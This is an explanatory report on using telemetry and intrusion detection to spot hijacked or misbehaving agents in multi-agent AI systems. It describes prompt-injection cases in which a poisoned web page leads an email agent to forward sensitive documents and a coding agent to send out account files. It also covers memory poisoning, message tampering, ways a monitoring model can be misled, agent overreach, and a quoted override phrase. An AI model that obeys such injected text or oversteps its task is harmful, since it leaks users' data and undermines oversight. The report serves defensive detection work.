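# Using AI observability signals to detect security breaches among cooperating AI agents

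## How agents cooperate and how one compromised agent affects the rest

AI observability is the practice of recording what an AI system does while it runs, so that the people responsible for it can follow its behaviour and diagnose failures. Engineers first collected these records to debug applications built on language models. Security teams now also search them for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, or that an agent has begun to act outside its task. This search is harder when agents cooperate, because an agent that reads hostile text can pass it to a second agent with wider access, and the damage then appears in a different agent from the one the attacker first reached.

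### Agents, coordinators and workers

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The scaffolding gives the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a request for outside software to do something such as read a file or send an email. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats as the model chooses its next step. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

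In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task among themselves. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) defines such a system as one in which each agent makes its own decisions and keeps its own private state, and the agents interact through messages or a shared environment. A common arrangement has one coordinator, also called an orchestrator or lead agent, and several workers.

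Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such arrangement. The lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each a brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent waits for them, decides whether it needs more research, and finally passes everything to another agent that adds citations. Most of the lead agent's information about the outside world therefore comes from text written by other models.

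Agents that belong to different companies can also delegate to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for doing this. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it. When a client sends it a message, the agent opens a task with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed", and returns the finished product as an artifact. Agents use MCP to call tools and A2A to hand work to other agents. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client can't see its tools, memory or plan. This makes it easy to connect different companies' systems, but the client's records don't show what happens inside the other company.

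### A poisoned page and an email agent

A Microsoft security blog post on observability for AI systems gives an example of how an attack can spread from one agent to another. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and passes the poisoned content back. The email agent trusts this content because it came from another agent rather than directly from the web. Under the attacker's influence, it then forwards sensitive documents to unauthorized recipients.

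The technique is prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. An attacker can inject the text directly by typing it into the user's input field. In the example the injection is indirect, because the text is in material that the agent fetches while working. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to developers building agents that combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into one model input, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Other kinds of software have had the same flaw for decades. Once the research agent has paraphrased the page, even the visible signs that the text came from an outside source may be gone.

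An ordinary monitoring dashboard would show nothing wrong during this attack. It tracks uptime, response time and error rates, which in Microsoft's phrase "stay green" because the web page loads, the research agent answers promptly and the mail server accepts the message. Each agent's actions also look normal on their own, since the research agent read a page and reported on it, and the email agent sent an email. To detect the attack, someone would have to connect the steps and see that text from an unknown website had entered the email agent's input shortly before it attached documents the user had not mentioned. Microsoft therefore recommends that developers record, for every run, which pieces of content made up the model's input, where each piece came from and how far the system trusted it.

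### Three places of attack

An interaction graph helps to sort the possibilities. It is a drawing of a multi-agent system in which agents are points and message channels are lines. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, a defence that screens messages before agents act on them, write the working of such a system as

Rᵢ(t) = LLMᵢ(Q, {Rⱼ(t−1)}),

where Q is the task and the response R of agent i in round t depends on the responses that its neighbours j gave in the round before. An attacker can alter the agent i itself, or a message Rⱼ on its way, or can leave it to the repeated rounds to carry an early alteration further.

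An attacker can compromise a single agent through its instructions, its memory or its tools. The email example is an attack on instructions. In memory poisoning, a false record enters the store that an agent keeps between tasks and can change its behaviour long after the conversation that planted it. A tool can mislead an agent through the results it returns or through the description of what it is for. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several of these routes on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They counted an attempt as successful when the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Attacks through the user's input succeeded in 19% of attempts, and attacks through tool outputs in 43%. These figures are at the high end because Paul and Nandy reworked payloads that failed in early rounds, ran every attack on three models from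 2024, and reported the highest rate among the three.

Two uncompromised agents can still harm each other if someone changes the messages between them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls this attack "Agent-in-the-Middle", in which the attacker eavesdrops on the traffic and inserts instructions into it. The named sender did not write the altered message, so defenders need to treat this case differently from a compromised agent. Shi and colleagues point out that cutting off the sender would remove a healthy agent. Their system instead discards the message and asks the sender for a new one.

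A compromised agent can spread an attack through the system by writing and sending messages itself. Paul and Nandy, who put such messages in a category of their own, report a success rate of 31%. Attacks that exploited the coordinator's own routing or collection of results succeeded 28% of the time. Finding and removing the agent that an attacker controls is not always enough, because it may already have converted others. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these converted agents "infected". They gave correct answers at first and wrong ones later. The researchers let attacking agents act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with those agents with one that also dealt with the infected ones. When the infected agents were left in place, the success rate after three rounds was higher by 11% for memory attacks and by 30% for tool attacks.

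In a small pilot, Shi and colleagues attacked the tools of one agent in a six-agent network and compared each agent's state, expressed as a list of numbers, with its state in a clean run. No agent's state deviated by more than 3.00%, but the combined state of the system deviated by 51.78%. A detector with a separate threshold for each agent could well miss such an attack. However, the 51.78% figure reflects how the states were combined as well as how the attack spread. Simply placing the six states end to end could not produce a larger relative deviation for the whole system than for its most disturbed agent.

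An attack can spread between agents that do not communicate directly, because shared documents and persistent memory can carry it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that attacks reached 60 to 80% of simulated agents even with a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. However, attacks do not always spread. In the small tests of *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an agent in a group chat revealed a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it. One injected prompt failed in all five attempts against a coordinator with sub-agents, but succeeded in three of five when the testers repeated it up to 15 times. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, warns that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems.

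### Hijack, overreach and ordinary fault

An email agent's records might show it sending forty documents to an address it has never used before. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, as in Microsoft's example. The user may instead have asked the agent to "get the contract moving", and the agent sent the whole folder to the other side's lawyers on its own initiative. Or the model may have confused two similar names in the address book. In all three cases, the log contains the same tool call, unfamiliar recipient and unusual volume.

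In the second case, overreach, the agent exceeds its task without being prompted to. NIST distinguishes attacks through hostile data and backdoors planted in a model from the risk that an uncompromised model still threatens security, for instance by pursuing a misaligned objective. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, likewise separates "rogue agents" from poisoned memory, spoofed messages and cascading failures. An ordinary fault involves neither an attacker nor a misaligned goal. For example, Anthropic's early research agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. A security analyst who saw any of this in a log without knowing the cause might reasonably suspect an attack.

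Hijacks, overreach and faults look alike to an anomaly detector because it measures how far behaviour lies from normal, not what caused it. To tell them apart, an analyst has to go back through the agent's inputs. In a hijack, the inputs include foreign text that the agent began to obey, which the analyst can find only if it was recorded. Overreach and faults leave no such text, and telling these two apart may require the agent's stated reasoning, if it exists and can be believed. The right response depends on the cause, since blocking a malicious website does nothing about an agent that oversteps of its own accord.

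### Measuring detection

Microsoft defines observability of AI systems as the ability to monitor, understand and troubleshoot what a system does from end to end. It relies on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself: logs of single events, metrics such as the number of tool calls, and traces that link the steps of one task. One use of telemetry is anomaly detection, which builds a model of normal behaviour (the baseline) and raises an alert when an observation is too far from it. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a guide for companies that run such systems, recommends these baselines on the grounds that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of whether an AI system is working properly.

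People who maintain agent systems often use "anomaly" in a broader sense. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as anything before, during or after a run that interrupts the task or keeps the agents from completing it effectively, including hallucinated facts as well as attacks. Task success is a poor test of security, because the user in Microsoft's example may get a good answer even as the documents are sent outside the organization.

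Normal behaviour is itself hard to pin down. Anthropic found that agents take different paths between runs even with identical prompts; one may search three sources and another ten, and both may be right. A baseline wide enough to accept all of this leaves room for an attack inside it, and a narrow one produces false alarms. The usual measures of a detector express the two sides of that trade. Take an invented case of 1,000 agent runs, 20 of which contain an attack:

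| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless runs that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.38.

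Three of every four alerts in the example are false, although the detector wrongly flags only one harmless run in twenty. Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless runs, the same detector would reach a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86 with the same recall and false positive rate. Scores on balanced benchmarks can therefore be much higher than those a company would get in practice.

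All four numbers also depend on the anomaly score at which the detector raises an alert. AUROC (or AUC) doesn't require choosing this threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless run, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

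Attack success rate measures how often an attack has its intended effect. Some studies report it as a share of trials and others as a share of agents. An attack can succeed even after the detector has raised an alert, if nobody acts in time, and a defence can lower the success rate without detecting anything, for example by denying an agent tools it does not need. The rate also depends on the attacker's effort. In NIST's tests on an October 2024 model, an agent counted as hijacked when it completed the attacker's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed against that model, succeeded 81% of the time. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

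## What agent telemetry records and what it leaves out

A detector can only measure what the agents' software has recorded. Most of that telemetry consists of traces. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one timed step of a task, such as a call to a model. Makers of monitoring tools at first invented their own field names for these steps. OpenTelemetry, an open project that maintains vendor-neutral telemetry formats, now publishes a shared vocabulary in its semantic conventions for generative AI.

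The vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, lists additions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including conventions for MCP and a span for a whole workflow. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still in "Development" status there on August 21, with no official release. Older and newer names therefore coexist. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry said existing software should keep emitting the old names by default. A detection rule that looks only for the new name misses records from agents that use the old one.

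### One task as a trace

Three types of span cover most of an agent's work. In the text from before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the span for invoking an agent, which records the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the other two. The span for a model call records the provider, the model, settings such as temperature, the number of input and output tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the reason the model stopped. The span for a tool call records the tool's name, type and description, and a call identifier. All three include an error type if the step failed.

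These fields contain almost none of the text that the agents read and wrote. Prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in fields, which stay empty unless a developer switches them on. A tool's description is an exception. If an attacker hides an instruction there, it may be recorded by default, but only once the agent calls that tool. The full list of tools offered to the model is also opt-in.

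The invented trace below follows Microsoft's example of the poisoned web page. Bold type marks the fields that a security detector would use.

| Span | Inside span | Step | Recorded by default | Recorded only if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Invoke email agent | **agent name**, version, conversation identifier | **user's request** |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | model, 800 input tokens | decision to ask the research agent |
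| 3 | 1 | Invoke research agent | **agent name**, conversation identifier | question sent, **answer returned** |
| 4 | 3 | Model call | model, 600 input tokens | decision to fetch a page |
| 5 | 3 | Tool call: fetch_page | **tool name** | **web address, page text** |
| 6 | 3 | Model call | model, **9,400 input tokens** | page text again, summary |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | model, 1,300 input tokens | summary, decision to send files |
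| 8 | 1 | Tool call: send_email | **tool name** | **recipient, attachments** |

With the default fields alone, a detector can determine that the email agent consulted the research agent, that the research agent fetched an unusually long page, and that an email followed. If the email agent rarely sends anything after a web lookup, this sequence may be enough for an alert. The default fields don't show that the recipient was new or that the page contained instructions. With the opt-in fields, the detector can compare the recipient and attachments with the user's request and search the page for the text that changed the agents' behavior.

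Microsoft recommends recording the origin of each passage in a model's input and how far the system trusted it, but even the full record has no field for this on these spans. The nearest substitute is a label giving each message's role, such as "user" or "tool". In span 7, that label would at best show that the summary came from the research agent. An analyst would have to trace the summary back through spans 6 and 5 to reach the website.

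### Joining the records of several agents

This backward search works because each span carries its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of the span that caused it. Within a single program, the instrumentation passes these identifiers on automatically. When one agent calls another over a network, the calling agent has to send them with the request, and the receiving agent has to attach them to its own spans. If either agent doesn't, the research agent starts a new trace, and the records contain no link between the page it read and the email that followed.

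*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents from IBM that help engineers query monitoring data. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes a separate log. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that engineers could follow requests directly if the agents passed trace identifiers over A2A.

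Without shared identifiers, an analyst can try to match the logs by time and wording, which may work when traffic is low. If the research agent handles forty requests a minute and paraphrases everything it reads, several requests could fit the same email. An automatic detector has more difficulty because it receives two traces that each look ordinary.

A conversation identifier solves part of the problem by showing which spans belong together, but unlike the link from a span to its parent, it doesn't show which step caused which. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires customers to put the identifier on every span so that its product can group all the traces of a conversation, and advises them to give each agent a unique name. Software that follows OpenTelemetry is expected to record the identifier only when it is available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves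 may have to add it by hand.

Traces leave out some connections. An agent from another company appears as one span in the client's records, because the A2A protocol hides that agent's tools and plan. Poisoned memory can cause harm weeks after a task wrote the false entry, in a new task with a separate trace. To connect the two tasks, the system would have to record which task wrote each memory entry and which later tasks read it.

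### Recording from outside the application

An agent's instrumentation records only what passes through the agent's framework. If the agent runs a shell command, the trace shows a successful tool call, but the programs that the command starts may leave no spans. Ordinary system monitoring captures every program and file access but not the model's instructions, and without those, a script for data analysis looks much like a malicious one.

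*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by recording at the edges of the application. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, whereas a packet capture on the network would yield only encrypted data. A second records when the agent starts other programs, opens files or makes network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from everything except the agent and the programs descended from it.

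AgentSight then looks for evidence that the model's response led to an action. It checks whether the acting program descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the action. After merging related events, it sends the resulting trace to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

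To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent down, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three developer tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Running time rose by 3.4% for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The average increase was 2.9%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3% overhead. The increase for writing code was about one second on a 22.5-second task, and with three runs it could partly reflect normal variation in the model's response time. The figures also don't include the price of the second model.

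Zheng and colleagues tested attack detection on one staged case. They asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt told the agent to read a file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build, and the agent did so. AgentSight captured 521 events from the first page request to the transfer and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's task. This shows that the method can connect an injected prompt to its effects on the computer, but one attack is too few to estimate recall, and the paper reports no false positive rate.

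Zheng and colleagues also followed six coding agents that worked on the same repository. The 3,153 events left after merging showed that the agents delayed one another by locking shared files. This was a coordination fault, so AgentSight's ability to follow an attack from one agent to another is still untested. AgentSight also needs access to the computer on which an agent runs, so it cannot monitor agents hosted by another company. The second model reads the attacker's text as part of the trace, so the same kind of injection could mislead it.

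### Which signals reveal where a failure began

After an alert, an analyst needs to find the step where things went wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests which parts of a trace make this possible. It studies faults rather than attacks, but in both, the cause may come many steps before the visible damage.

Each trace in the benchmark comes from a simulated workflow that must update a particular record, such as a customer's order. To create a fault, Zhu and Pu made one component select a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong at first. Several steps later, the system looks up the reference, the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. The main set has 96 clean traces and 216 faulty ones. The faulty traces come in pairs that share a task and outcome but differ in where the fault began. Five language models had to decide whether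 a fault had occurred and identify the step that introduced it.

With the full trace, every model detected the faults with an F1 of at least 99.3%. The share of cases in which they named the right step ranged from 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to a set of generic fields compatible with OpenTelemetry. Detection stayed at 99.5% or higher, but no model found the right step more than 0.5% of the time. In 99.0% of cases, the models instead pointed to the step where the damage appeared. The reduced traces omitted the content of the agents' decisions. Developers could record some of that content through the opt-in fields, so the result applies only to sparse traces, not to all traces the conventions allow.

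A second experiment, on 144 of the faulty traces, divided the telemetry into seven groups of signals and removed one group at a time. The table gives the share of faults for which the models named the right step, from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Signal removed | What it contained | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3–100.0% |
| Decisions | the reference that a component selected | 0% |
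| Provenance | the list linking references to records, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Propagation | links between steps and to earlier memory entries | 56.2–100.0% |
| Tools and state | inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results | 81.2–100.0% |
| Final check | expected and actual values | 39.6–99.3% |
| Status | success, failure and error text | 41.0–100.0% |

The remaining group, identity, contains the names and types of agents, steps and tools. Adding identity to a reduced set with decisions, provenance and the final check raised accuracy from 5.6–61.8% to 86.1–100.0%.

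The models scored zero without the decision signal partly because of the test's design. Removing that signal makes the two traces in a pair identical, so no method could identify the right step in more than half of the cases. The models scored zero instead of half because they nearly always chose the later step at which the system looked up the reference. Removing tool inputs and outputs did little harm, and four of the five models did as well or better without them. This probably would not hold for a hijacked email agent, because the recipient is a tool argument and often the best evidence available.

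Detection was also easier than it would be in an attack, because every fault in the benchmark ended with a failed check. In Microsoft's example, the email went out and no check failed. But finding the origin was also hard in less artificial data. On 218 failure traces from three existing agent systems, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of cases with the full trace and in none after Zhu and Pu removed the content.

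Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of identical traces that had different origins, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 named an origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max always did. Instructing the models to rule out other explanations before answering reduced these unsupported answers for the first three models but had no effect on the last two. A company that uses a model to investigate alerts could therefore shut down the wrong agent based on a confident guess.

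### Privacy, sampling and trust in the log

The content that an investigation needs is also the most sensitive part of the record and the most expensive to store. OpenTelemetry omits it by default because of storage costs, privacy regulation and the need to restrict who can read users' data. Developers can write it directly onto the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with only a reference on the span.

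Separate storage leaves legal questions open. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) notes that sending prompts to an outside monitoring service may cause a company problems under European data protection law and the American law on health records, including with the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary. The paper's proposed compliance framework reads system configuration data and never takes in prompts. A security detector under the same restriction could detect unusual sequences of tool calls but could not find the injected text that caused them.

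Companies also save money by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. If a company keeps a random 5%, an attack that takes place in a single trace has a 95% chance of being lost. If the attacker repeats it in ten tasks, the chance that at least one trace is kept is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The problem is worse when traces from different agents aren't linked. If the email agent and the research agent produce separate traces and the company samples them independently, it keeps both halves of an attack only 0.25% of the time.

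Choosing which traces to keep by their features helps only if an attack changes those features. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span to support sampling decisions. For a model call, they are the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. For a tool call, the only field is the operation. A hijacked email agent may have the same values as an uncompromised one. A rule that keeps all failed or slow runs would miss Microsoft's example too. A company could instead wait until a run ends and keep every trace in which an agent sent data outside the company, but it would have to hold all traces until then. OpenTelemetry also recommends that software that uploads content to separate storage do so regardless of the sampling decision, so the text of an attack can remain available even if its span is discarded.

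All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. An agent's instrumentation commonly runs in the same program as the agent, so an attacker who can run code there can switch off the instrumentation, delete entries or write false ones. A prompt injection that only changes what the model does is less of a threat to the log, because the framework still records the tool calls. But the injection also influences the reasons the model gives for those calls.

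*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a product description by the company's own staff, proposes storing a cryptographic hash with each record to make later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data, so altered data will no longer match it. This exposes edits unless the attacker can also replace the hashes, but it can't expose entries that were false from the start or actions the agent never logged. To detect those, defenders need a second record that the agent does not control, such as AgentSight's kernel events or the mail server's own log. If the mail server sent a message that is missing from the agent's trace, defenders have a reason to investigate.

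## Conventional intrusion detection and what it sees of agent traffic

Most companies already keep records that their agents do not control. Firewalls record connections, servers record logins, and security software on each computer records which programs run. An intrusion detection system (IDS) searches records like these for signs of attack. Such systems are decades older than AI agents, so a company may have one monitoring its agents' traffic before anyone writes a detector for agents.

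### Signatures and anomalies

An intrusion detection system (IDS) can watch a network or a single computer (a host). In either place, it can look for known attacks or for unusual behavior.

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack. On a host, it may be a run of bytes in a malicious file. On a network, it may be a command that a particular family of malware sends. Suricata, an open-source network IDS, captures packets, reassembles each connection and compares the result with its rules. When a rule matches, the alert names the attack, so the analyst knows what to look for. But signatures cover only attacks that someone has already described, and a rule for content cannot match encrypted text. Agents' calls to remote tools usually travel under TLS, the encryption used for web traffic. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) explains that Suricata can then examine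 only the opening handshake and statistics about the flow, unless the company decrypts the traffic at a proxy.

Signatures detect prompt injection poorly, even in decrypted traffic, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways and in any language. A rule that searches for "ignore your previous instructions" would flag a security newsletter that quotes the phrase, and it would miss an injection worded as "the user has since changed her mind".

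Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack, so it can catch new ones. One network example looks for beaconing, the repeated connections malware makes to its operator's command-and-control server for instructions, often at regular intervals. RITA, a free tool, reads a log of connections and scores each pair of computers from 0 to 1 for beaconing. According to Active Countermeasures' *Threat Hunting Over the Network With Zeek and RITA*, analysts should give priority to scores above 0.80, although harmless software such as a computer's clock synchronization also beacons. Black Hills Information Security's *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA* explains that a very regular connection deserves a look because it is not human behavior, even though it may be innocent. An agent's traffic isn't human behavior either, so regularity is a weaker clue on a network full of agents.

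In Microsoft's example of the poisoned web page, a network sensor would record encrypted connections to the model's provider, a website and a mail server. A host sensor would record the usual program running. If the email agent and the research agent run inside one program, the message that carries the attack between them never crosses the network.

### Denning's profiles of normal use

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at SRI International, set out the general form of anomaly detection in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a system requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal an attack even if the defenders don't know about the weakness.

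Denning's model starts from audit records with six parts: the subject that acted, the action, the object acted on, any error condition, the resources used and the time. From these records, the system builds profiles of how each subject normally behaves, such as how often a user logs in. It then compares new activity with the profile. One of Denning's tests uses the mean m and standard deviation s of past values, and raises an alert when a new value falls outside the range

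m ± d·s,

where the operator chooses d. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, no more than 1/d² of values can fall outside that range by chance. For d = 4, that is at most 6.25%.

Suppose an email agent sends an average of 12 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 3. With d = 4, the test raises an alert above 24 emails. A hijacked agent that attaches forty documents to a single extra email would not trigger an alert, because 13 emails in a day is normal. To catch it, the detector would have to count something else, such as attachments or new recipients. In Denning's similar example of a leak, a user who is stealing documents might send them to a remote printer that he doesn't normally use.

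Agent telemetry has close counterparts to all but one of Denning's six parts. OpenTelemetry's default fields leave out the object, such as the recipient of an email.

### Short sequences of system calls

A profile of a user has to change as the user's habits change. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, looked for something steadier and chose the behavior of programs. A program uses system calls to have the operating system open a file or start another program. Forrest and colleagues recorded the order of these calls in programs that run with administrator rights, but ignored their timing and their arguments, such as file names.

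Their worked example has a normal trace of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. These are operations on files and memory, but the method doesn't depend on what they do. In a new trace, the fourth call is open instead of mmap. The table shows a four-call window sliding along both traces.

| Window | Normal trace | New trace | Does the new window occur in the normal trace? |
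|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap, mmap | open, read, mmap, **open** | No |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap, open | read, mmap, **open**, open | No |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit | mmap, **open**, open, getrlimit | No |
| 4 | mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap | **open**, open, getrlimit, mmap | No |
| 5 | open, getrlimit, mmap, close | open, getrlimit, mmap, close | Yes |

One changed call produces four unseen windows out of five. Forrest and colleagues used a finer count based on pairs of calls within the window. They recorded which calls follow each other one, two or three places later. A trace of eight calls contains 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 such pairs, and in the new trace four of them never occur in the normal one:

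- open followed by open, one place later
- read followed by open, two places later
- open followed by getrlimit, two places later
- open followed by open, three places later

The anomaly score is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%.

The main experiment used sendmail, a mail server program. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 artificial messages covering as many normal variations as they could think of, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 different pairs described all this activity, and almost no new pairs appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. They then ran attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a printing program with its own baseline.

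| Trace | Unseen pairs, window of six |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail write to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through an overlong log message, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless loop of forwarded mail | 1.8% |

Every attack scored above zero. But the forwarding loop, a configuration mistake, scored six times as high as the mail alias attack, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would flag the mistake too. The results also can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, because Forrest and colleagues added every unseen pair from a normal message to the baseline, which guaranteed that the test messages would score zero. They had not yet tried the method on a mail server with real users.

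The method works because a program's code is fixed and makes its system calls at fixed places. An intruder who replaces the code, or pushes the program into an unusual error state, changes the sequence of calls. A prompt injection does neither. The software around the model runs the same code to send an email whoever the recipient is, and the method ignores arguments such as the recipient's address. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss an intruder who uses another person's account, because such an intruder can do harm through normal operations. A hijacked agent is similar because it misuses access that its owner gave it.

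Coding agents write and run new programs as part of their ordinary work, so a baseline of their system calls would have to accept almost anything. Such baselines should work better for the servers that provide tools to agents. An MCP server that looks up customer records, for example, is an ordinary program with fixed code. An attacker who exploits a programming error in it would probably disturb its system calls, as the attacks on sendmail disturbed sendmail's.

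### Why learned detectors rarely reached operation

For two decades after Denning's paper, researchers trained anomaly detectors on network traffic while companies continued to rely mostly on signatures. In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this gap between research and practice. They compared intrusion detection with fields where machine learning had succeeded, such as product recommendation, character recognition and spam filtering, and found several differences. Most of these differences also apply to agent traffic, to varying degrees.

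Learning algorithms are better at recognizing more of what they have seen than at noticing something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns from normal traffic alone and treats everything else as suspect, which works only if the training data cover all normal behavior. This is the "closed world" assumption. It is hard to satisfy for agents that take a different path on every run, as Anthropic's do. However, an agent with a narrow job comes closer to satisfying it than an office network does. With five tools there are only 5³ = 125 possible sequences of three tool calls, and a company could observe the common ones within days. The company can also stage prompt injections against its own agent and train the detector on the results, so that it learns from attacks as well as normal behavior.

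Mistakes also do more harm in security than in the other fields. A bad product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, but a missed attack can do serious damage, and false alerts, which can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, take up analysts' time. Agents may add to this work, because an analyst may have to read text from several agents to decide whether one alert is real.

Sommer and Paxson also describe a semantic gap between the deviation a detector reports and what the analyst needs to know, which is what happened and whether it matters. Agent records can be better than network data here because they can include the user's request, which states in plain language what the agent was supposed to do. An analyst can compare the agent's actions with that request. This advantage disappears if the company doesn't record the content of requests and tool calls, or if the detector uses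 only connection data. If an alert shows only that an agent made 300 connections instead of the usual 100, the cause could be a hijack or a difficult question from the user.

Network traffic varies enormously, even in basic properties such as the volume of data and the length of connections. Sommer and Paxson note that averages over longer periods are steadier. This is probably true of agent activity too, but a poisoned web page may affect only one run, which would barely change a daily average. Developers also replace models and rewrite instructions, and either change can suddenly alter an agent's normal behavior.

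Finally, detectors are hard to test. In 2010 the standard public data sets were a decade old, companies were reluctant to share traffic that contained private information, and simulated traffic lacked the variety of real traffic. Agent traces are at least as sensitive, and many tests of detectors for agents rely on simulated tasks. Attackers can also change their behavior in response to a detector, a problem that software for reading scanned text doesn't face.

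Sommer and Paxson did not rule out machine learning for intrusion detection, but they advised researchers to keep the scope narrow, decide in advance which attacks a detector should find, and understand why it works. A detector for one agent with a known job follows this advice better than one detector for all of a company's AI traffic.

### Profiles of users and profiles of agents

Security companies have turned Denning's profiles into products that monitor employees' accounts. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at the vendor Exabeam, describes a baseline that covers the systems a person uses, their usual login pattern, the data they handle, and any administrative actions. A thief with a valid password can get past the login page but will probably behave differently from the account's owner.

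Working hours are one of the clearest signals for detecting misuse of a person's account. If an accountant logs in at 3 a.m. for the first time in five years, there is reason to call them. An agent may run at any hour, for example to answer customers around the world, so a login at that time is weak evidence of a breach. Timing is still useful for agents with a fixed schedule, since activity at noon would be odd for an agent that reconciles invoices every night at 2 a.m.

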